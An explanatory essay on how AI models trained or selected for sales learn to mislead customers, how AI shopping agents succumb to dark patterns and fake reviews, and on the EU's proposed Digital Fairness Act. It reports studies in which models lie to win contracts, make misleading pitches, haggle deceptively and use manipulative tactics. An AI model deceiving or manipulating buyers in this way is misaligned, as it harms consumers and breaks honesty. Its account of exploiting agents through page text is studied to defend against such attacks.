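The researchers also checked whether real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the trained model's pitch won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, which is close to the result with simulated customers. Each person made about 24 choices, so the evidence is weaker than if 925 people had made one choice each. The check measured the pitches' appeal but did not test the effect of deception, since at a rate of 2.6 percent only about one of the 49 trained pitches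 would have been misleading.

A small effect could still grow if a company kept retraining its model. Suppose 2 percent of a model's pitches are misleading, a misleading pitch beats an honest one 60 percent of the time, and each new version copies the winners exactly. The misleading share would rise to 2.4 percent after one round of retraining and to 11 percent after ten. El and Zou ran one round, so they could not observe this growth.

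### Training a model to bargain

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained a model directly on profit and found a clearer loss of honesty. In their test, two AI models haggle as buyer and seller over everyday goods such as a kilogram of rice. For example, the seller might accept no less than $1, while the buyer can get the rice elsewhere for $2. In each round, both name a price and send a message. Once the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

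The researchers rewarded Qwen3-8B only for its share of the $1 gap. When they trained it as a seller that knew the buyer's limit, it raised the price by 35 or 47 percent of the gap (35 or 47 cents in the example), depending on the training algorithm. With one algorithm, the average price ended up higher than the goods were worth to the buyer.

GPT-5.2 rated honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for helping the other side even against one's own interest. Training lowered the seller's rating by up to 0.72. Training models as buyers also lowered their honesty rating, by 0.35, and they pushed prices down by 45 percent of the gap. The same pattern appeared with more expensive goods that the model had not been trained on.

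The trained seller seems to have gained mainly by making tougher offers. When the researchers removed its messages, the seller still got high prices, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 63 to 2.5 percent. Perhaps the messages kept buyers bargaining when they would otherwise have given up.

Models were not very honest even when they had not been trained to make a profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and all scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty when they knew the other side's limit but the other side did not know theirs. A score of 1 means misleading but technically true, and 2 means withholding information without lying. Their dishonesty did not help them, because the less informed side usually got the better price.

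Low scores in haggling are less worrying than false claims about a product, because few people expect a seller to reveal the lowest price they would take. The scores also depend on which AI model assigns them, and the only human check was one of the researchers rating 20 negotiations. But the fall in honesty appeared with both training algorithms and under a second AI judge, so it is better established than the rise in Llama's misleading pitches.

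### Which experiments involve selection

Some experiments described as evolution involve little selection. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two AI bidders compete for a contract, and GPT-4o plays the client. After one session, a bidder reflects on what happened and rewrites its own instructions. The researchers did not retrain the model or make several versions compete to survive. *Evolving Deception* calls deception "evolutionarily stable", which means a few honest newcomers could not take over a population of deceivers, but the experiment had no population in which to test this.

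The results still show that models readily lie to win business. Before any reflection, six models given no instructions about honesty told at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 percent of sessions. After GPT-5 rewrote its instructions, its win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 percent.

The contest gave the bidders a strong reason to lie. In the published example, a client has $5,000 and needs a website in 14 days. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. The client also never finds out whether the winner delivered.

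Ying and colleagues told some bidders to win honestly, and these bidders also did well. Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract in a smaller test of ten scenarios. However, about 40 percent of these bidders' turns still contained falsehoods, so their success does not show that honesty wins contracts either.

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) did use selection in *EvoEmo*, but for buyers rather than sellers. They had an AI buyer act out sequences of emotions, using prompts such as "You feel angry", while it haggled over goods from Craigslist. They kept the sequences that got good prices quickly, then combined and randomly changed them to make the next generation. The average saving rose from 11 percent of the asking price after one generation to 42 percent after five.

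Sellers in the experiment by Long and colleagues used manipulative tactics, such as threatening to raise the price in five rounds or lying about an item's condition. Long and colleagues report that the sellers learned these tactics through selection, but they cannot have, because the sellers never changed during the experiment. More likely, the models already used these tactics when playing a seller, or the emotional buyers provoked them. The buyers provide better evidence of manipulation, because they learned to exploit weaknesses in particular models. For example, GPT-5-mini sellers gave way to anger and disgust, while DeepSeek sellers were more sensitive to sadness and fear.

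### Reputation and warranties

None of these experiments let a deceived customer complain, leave a bad review or shop elsewhere next time. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market with some of these restraints on sellers. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all played by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose whether to make high-quality goods for $4 or low-quality goods for $2, and could advertise either as high quality. The platform fixed the prices at $8 and $3. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and then gave the seller a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

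In one version of the market, sellers could also offer a warranty by staking money on their claim, with a stake of $8 for a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the stake if it was false.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |
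| Sells low quality as high with a warranty, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false warranty with probability *p*, lying earns the seller 6 − 8*p* on average. Selling a high-quality product honestly earns 4, so lying under warranty is less profitable than honesty once *p* is more than a quarter. A buyer should challenge whenever the chance of a lie is more than one in eight, because the expected payout is then more than $1.

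Making warranties available alongside ratings cut deceptive sales from about 46 per run (13 percent of all sales) to 14 (3 percent). Sellers' profits rose by about a third and buyers' gains nearly doubled, because more sellers offered high-quality goods. *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) had already found that staked claims reduced deception when AI sellers faced 250 human participants.

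The experiment is not a fair test of reputation. The buyers had far more money than they needed to buy all the goods, and every item sold. Because prices were also fixed, a bad rating never reduced a seller's sales or income. Purely profit-seeking sellers would have lied every time, but GPT-4o lied in only 13 percent of sales. Training it on profit might make it lie more often.

Warranties also worked less well when the researchers added messages about a price war to the sellers' discussions. Deceptive sales then averaged 8.0 with warranties and 9.8 without. The figure without warranties had earlier been 46, and it apparently fell because the sellers could now talk to one another, so these results depend heavily on the set-up.

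A warranty can only cover claims that someone can check. A buyer could challenge the claim that a watch case is silicone, but probably not the claim that it is made of "high-quality materials". If warranties made false claims expensive, models trained to sell might make vague claims more often.

Companies that provide models can also restrict what customers train them to do. OpenAI's training service rejected the election task as unsafe when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell.

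### AI agents that buy

Customers might protect themselves by having an AI agent shop for them. An agent can read the small print and compare a hundred shops without getting tired. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to make searching and contracting easier. They also expect new problems, including prices that are harder to compare, and leave open whether people will benefit overall.

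So far, agents have been worse than people at avoiding dark patterns. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents on 700 web tasks, such as buying a cheap bouquet from a page where expensive delivery was already selected. The dark patterns worked on agents 55 to 79 percent of the time and on people about 31 to 33 percent of the time. On copies of the generated pages without the dark patterns, the agents completed nearly every task and never took the unwanted action.

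Fake popularity messages and reviews worked on 60 to 94 percent of agents, depending on the model, but on only 18 percent of people. Agents may treat text on a page as an instruction or a fact, whereas people have learned to ignore much of it. The gap was smaller for costs added without asking, which worked on 55 percent of people and 50 to 86 percent of agents.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to agents, because the researchers used an AI agent's attempts to make 600 of the pages harder. But agents also did about twice as badly as people on the other 100 tasks, which came from real websites. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) found that agents complete fewer tasks on average when several dark patterns appear together.

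It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. Cuvin and colleagues found that larger models and those that reasoned for longer were more susceptible, although in their main comparison GPT-5 did slightly better than the older GPT-4o. But *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) found that larger models served their users more faithfully in a different setting. Cuvin and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact failure rates they reported are probably out of date.

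Sellers can also influence agents without hiding anything. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites an experiment called ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short persuasive messages caused large, predictable shifts in agents' choices. An agent should respond to a lower price, but one that prefers whatever appears first on the page is easy to exploit.

### From simulated markets to real ones

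Simulated customers are a poor substitute for human ones. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites a benchmark of 31,865 real online shopping sessions. The best model working from instructions alone predicted the shopper's next action only 12 percent of the time, and the models tended to buy more than the real shoppers.

The simulated customers in El and Zou's experiment saw only the pitches, had to buy something and never received it. A real customer who ordered a silicone watch case and got a plastic one could return it and write a bad review, and El and Zou accept that such reactions might reduce deception. Their simulation is therefore more relevant to products whose faults customers discover late or never, such as food supplements, than to watch cases.

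Field trials would provide better evidence. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) reports a randomised field trial of a sales agent trained on commercial conversations. Such a trial could detect harm if it recorded returns, complaints and false statements as well as sales.

However, El and Zou point out that if AI agents do the buying, simulated customers are no longer just a substitute for real ones. A seller could practise at any time on the same model that its customers use, without annoying anyone. One of El and Zou's training runs took only an hour or two on a single graphics processor. Long and colleagues' buyers found different weaknesses in different models, and a seller could search for a buying agent's weaknesses in the same way.

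Customers would have advantages too. A developer that discovers such a weakness can fix it for every customer at once, which nobody can do for human shoppers. A buying agent could also compare each pitch with the manufacturer's own description, which El and Zou's simulated customers never saw.

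## The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, proposed the Digital Fairness Act. It would ban fake stock warnings and other manipulative designs, make subscriptions easier to leave and restrict loot boxes. The Commission could fine the largest offenders up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could save consumers €13.7 billion a year, including the value of their time. That is about €30 for each of the EU's 450 million consumers.

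The Act is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on a text, and neither has taken a position. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, cite a timetable under which the Act would be fully binding by 2030.

### Gaps in the existing rules

The EU already forbids misleading and aggressive selling under its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace this directive, which dates from before influencers, in-app purchases and the attention economy. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the old rules often cover dark patterns. But regulators need a complex legal assessment to show that each one is unfair, and dark patterns have kept spreading.

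Article 25 of the Digital Services Act also bans dark patterns, which it describes as interface designs that deceive or manipulate a platform's users. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that this ban leaves out anything the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. It also applies only to platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces. A shop that sells its own shoes can run a fake countdown timer without breaking Article 25, although the timer may well be unfair under the directive.

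### The ban on manipulative interfaces

Article 10 of the Act would extend the ban to every trader with a website or app. It covers interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to materially distort their economic behaviour in some other way. Amazon's old Prime sign-up pages would be an obvious target. Because the ban depends on an interface's likely effects, a company's own A/B tests could become evidence against it, for example if they showed that sales fell whenever the price was easy to see. Some companies would drop such designs, but others might just stop running tests that could be used against them in court.

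The Act would also ban ten designs in all circumstances, so a regulator would only have to show that a company had used one. The banned designs include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse an offer and repeated requests to reverse a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, adds false low-stock claims and pre-ticked extras.

A company could adapt by switching to the most profitable design not on the list of banned designs. Suppose 10 percent of visitors buy insurance on a plain page, 20 percent buy it when the box is already ticked, and 17 percent buy it when the box is empty but the button for refusing is small and grey. If the company switched to the grey button, banning pre-ticked boxes would remove only 3 of the 10 extra percentage points, unless a regulator could use the general ban against the grey button too. Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild design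 more than doubled sign-ups with changes about as subtle as the grey button.

The Commission could add designs to the list without passing a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* but consider it too narrow, because the Commission could not use it to update the Act's older list of banned practices, which also applies offline. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over whether the power is too broad, since the EU treaties reserve the essential parts of a law for Parliament and the Council.

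### An off switch for addictive features

The Act would treat the choice to keep using a service as a commercial decision, so its rules could apply even when nobody buys anything. Article 17 would require companies to let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and streaks, which count how many days in a row someone has used an app. It also mentions certain AI interactions, which might include a companion app's messages urging users to stay.

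The Commission considered having these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it could disrupt companies' business models and consumers' experience. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, argued that many adults like streaks for exercise or language learning, according to *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). That is a good reason to leave streaks on by default, but it does not explain why autoplay should be on too.

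Domínguez de Olazábal cites the Commission's consultation, in which 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted users to opt in to such features. This is weak evidence of what the public wants, because these people had chosen to respond and already favoured action. The better argument for an opt-in is that an off switch mainly helps sophisticated users, since naive ones see no need for it. An off switch also wouldn't help the students who stay on TikTok because their friends are there.

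Companies could also hide the switch deep in the settings or make the service unpleasant without the feature. Virkkunen said the option must be very visible. Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the Act for the Greens in Parliament, fears that this will produce another "cookie banner" that makes users go through tedious choices on every site. Article 29, which forbids any conduct that undermines the new digital rules, should stop the crudest evasions. But Domínguez de Olazábal worries that companies will argue that a manipulative feature is lawful because users could have turned it off.

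### Subscriptions and games

A free trial would become a paid subscription only if the customer confirmed the subscription at the end of the trial. Sellers would also have to send reminders before renewals and let people cancel online in a few clicks. Unlike the US rules on cancellation, the reminders could help people who have forgotten they are paying.

Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, notes that the confirmation rule covers only free trials, so a company could avoid it by charging one euro. Suppose 1,000 people try a €10-a-month service for free. Of these, 300 want to continue and another 300 would forget to cancel. Under the rule, only the first 300 would pay, for a total of €3,000 a month. If the company charged €1 for the trial and lost a fifth of each group, the remaining 240 willing subscribers and 240 forgetful ones would pay €4,800 a month, at least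 until the reminders arrived.

In video games, the Act targets virtual currencies, which can work like shrouded prices. If €10 buys 1,100 gems and a sword costs 950, few players will work out that the sword costs €8.64. Article 14 would require the game to show this price. The article would not by itself stop the company from selling gems only in bundles, which leaves the player with 150 gems and a reason to buy more. In games that minors use, virtual currencies would be off by default for minors until a parent approved.

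The Act would ban paid loot boxes for under-18s, along with features that let minors pay to win or progress. For everyone else, companies would have to disclose the odds and offer a way to switch loot boxes off. A company might respond by selling a monthly pass that includes "free" boxes, and regulators would have to decide whether the player had paid for them. Research has not established whether loot boxes cause gambling problems, so it is unknown how many the ban would prevent. The adults who lose the most may not use the off switch, a weakness it shares with casinos' voluntary spending limits.

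### Personalised advertisements and prices

Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling (automated predictions about a person) that uses sensitive data such as health or religion. It would also ban profiling-based advertising to people the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Article 13 would ban personalised prices that are likely to cause harm, but only if the trader knows with the same certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable.

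Traders would not have to collect extra data to find out which consumers are vulnerable. This protects privacy, but it also lets traders benefit from not knowing. A pricing system could learn that people who shop at three in the morning accept higher prices, without anyone at the company checking whether those shoppers are vulnerable.

The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog did not find that ban in Article 12. Its absence matters for an ad auction like Meta's, which shows more investment scams to people who have clicked on one before. A past click is not sensitive data, but it can show who is easy to deceive. The wider ban would have been harder to enforce, because regulators would have to distinguish exploiting a weakness from merely predicting what someone will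 click on.

The definition of vulnerability is also disputed. Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that personal circumstances, not only age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. But those circumstances must be of "such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Domínguez de Olazábal points out that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to a sales pitch, and these may often not meet that standard.

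### When breaking the rules still pays

The 6 percent fines would apply to widespread infringements across the EU, which the Commission could investigate itself under a companion law. Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion earns an extra €100 million a year from a banned design. It could be fined at most €600 million. If regulators have a 10 percent chance of catching it each year, the maximum fine would cost it an average of €60 million a year, and it would still gain €40 million a year by breaking the rule.

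Write *g* for the yearly gain, *p* for the yearly chance of a fine and *F* for its size. A company that cares only about money will break the rule if *g* is greater than *pF*, that is, if

*p* < *g* / *F*

In the example the threshold is one in six. It rises quickly if the regulator imposes less than the maximum.

| Fine | Chance of a fine each year | Average cost per year | Company's net gain per year |
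|---|---|---|---|
| €600 million | 10% | €60 million | €40 million |
| €600 million | 20% | €120 million | −€20 million |
| €100 million | 20% | €20 million | €80 million |
| €100 million | 50% | €50 million | €50 million |

If the company had a 10 percent chance of being caught each year, the design would last ten years on average and earn €1 billion before the company paid anything. The €600 million limit does not depend on how long the design was in use, but refunds would grow each year. The Act would make any breach of its digital rules automatically unfair, which would let customers use the existing legal remedies. However, the company would pay only what customers claimed, and many might not know they had lost anything.

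The fines available to national regulators would be smaller. In cross-border cases, national law would have to set the maximum fine at 4 percent or more of turnover in the affected countries. For a shop with €1 million in sales there, that is at least €40,000. If a fake timer earned the shop €20,000 a year and the shop had a 1 percent chance each year of a €40,000 fine, the fines would average €400 a year.

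### Objections from businesses

Business groups argue that the EU should enforce its existing rules before adding new ones. Three retail associations, quoted in EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), say the proposal would burden honest retailers with complex rules while competitors outside the EU ignore the current ones. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, told EUbusiness that a craftsperson with a web shop cannot be expected to navigate several overlapping laws.

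They are right that enforcement matters. In the example of the €10 billion company, doubling the chance of a maximum fine from 10 to 20 percent makes the banned design unprofitable. But that chance is low partly because regulators have to prove unfairness case by case, and a list of banned designs would make many cases much quicker. Regulators could also check for fake timers with a program like the one Mathur and colleagues used. To strengthen enforcement against foreign sellers, the companion law would require companies outside the EU to appoint a legal representative there, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026).

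The technology industry's main complaint is that the Act duplicates existing law (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). The proposal partly addresses this by letting the Digital Services Act take precedence where the two overlap. Busch thinks the Digital Fairness Act fits well with existing law and fills real gaps. Domínguez de Olazábal, who wants stronger rules, still finds the relationship between the two laws unclear. Companies would have 12 months to comply after the new law enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes as short for redesigning so many websites and apps.

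### AI agents and designs that nobody has listed

The Act would give people rights when they use an AI agent to shop. Busch and colleagues consider these rights especially important because they are meant to keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the rights would protect people well.

In Cuvin and colleagues' tests, dark patterns worked on AI agents about twice as often as on people. But Article 10 refers to interfaces that deceive *consumers*, so a shop whose page misled only agents might argue that it had deceived no consumer. A court could answer that the page still distorted the customer's economic behaviour, because the customer paid for the expensive delivery.

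A list of banned designs works best for designs with a fixed form, such as pre-ticked boxes, but a chatbot's replies vary. If the Commission banned companion apps from promising "one more thing" when a user says goodbye, a model trained to prolong conversations might learn to ask how the user's mother is doing instead, even if nobody at the company planned it. Adding a design to an EU list would also probably take months, whereas StubHub tested showing fees late in checkout in about ten days.

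Before the proposal, DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) urged the Commission to tackle the underlying conflict between companies, which want users' time and money, and users, who want to make their own choices. Such a broad rule is harder for companies to evade, but it is also harder for them to understand and makes violations harder for regulators to prove. Article 10 is a compromise because it is broad but applies only where an effect on consumers is likely.

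Regulators could test for that effect without knowing which trick caused it. They could compare how long people use a chatbot, or what they buy, when its developer rewards long conversations or sales and when it does not. Companies already run similar experiments on their customers, so asking for the results may be more useful than adding an eleventh design to the list.
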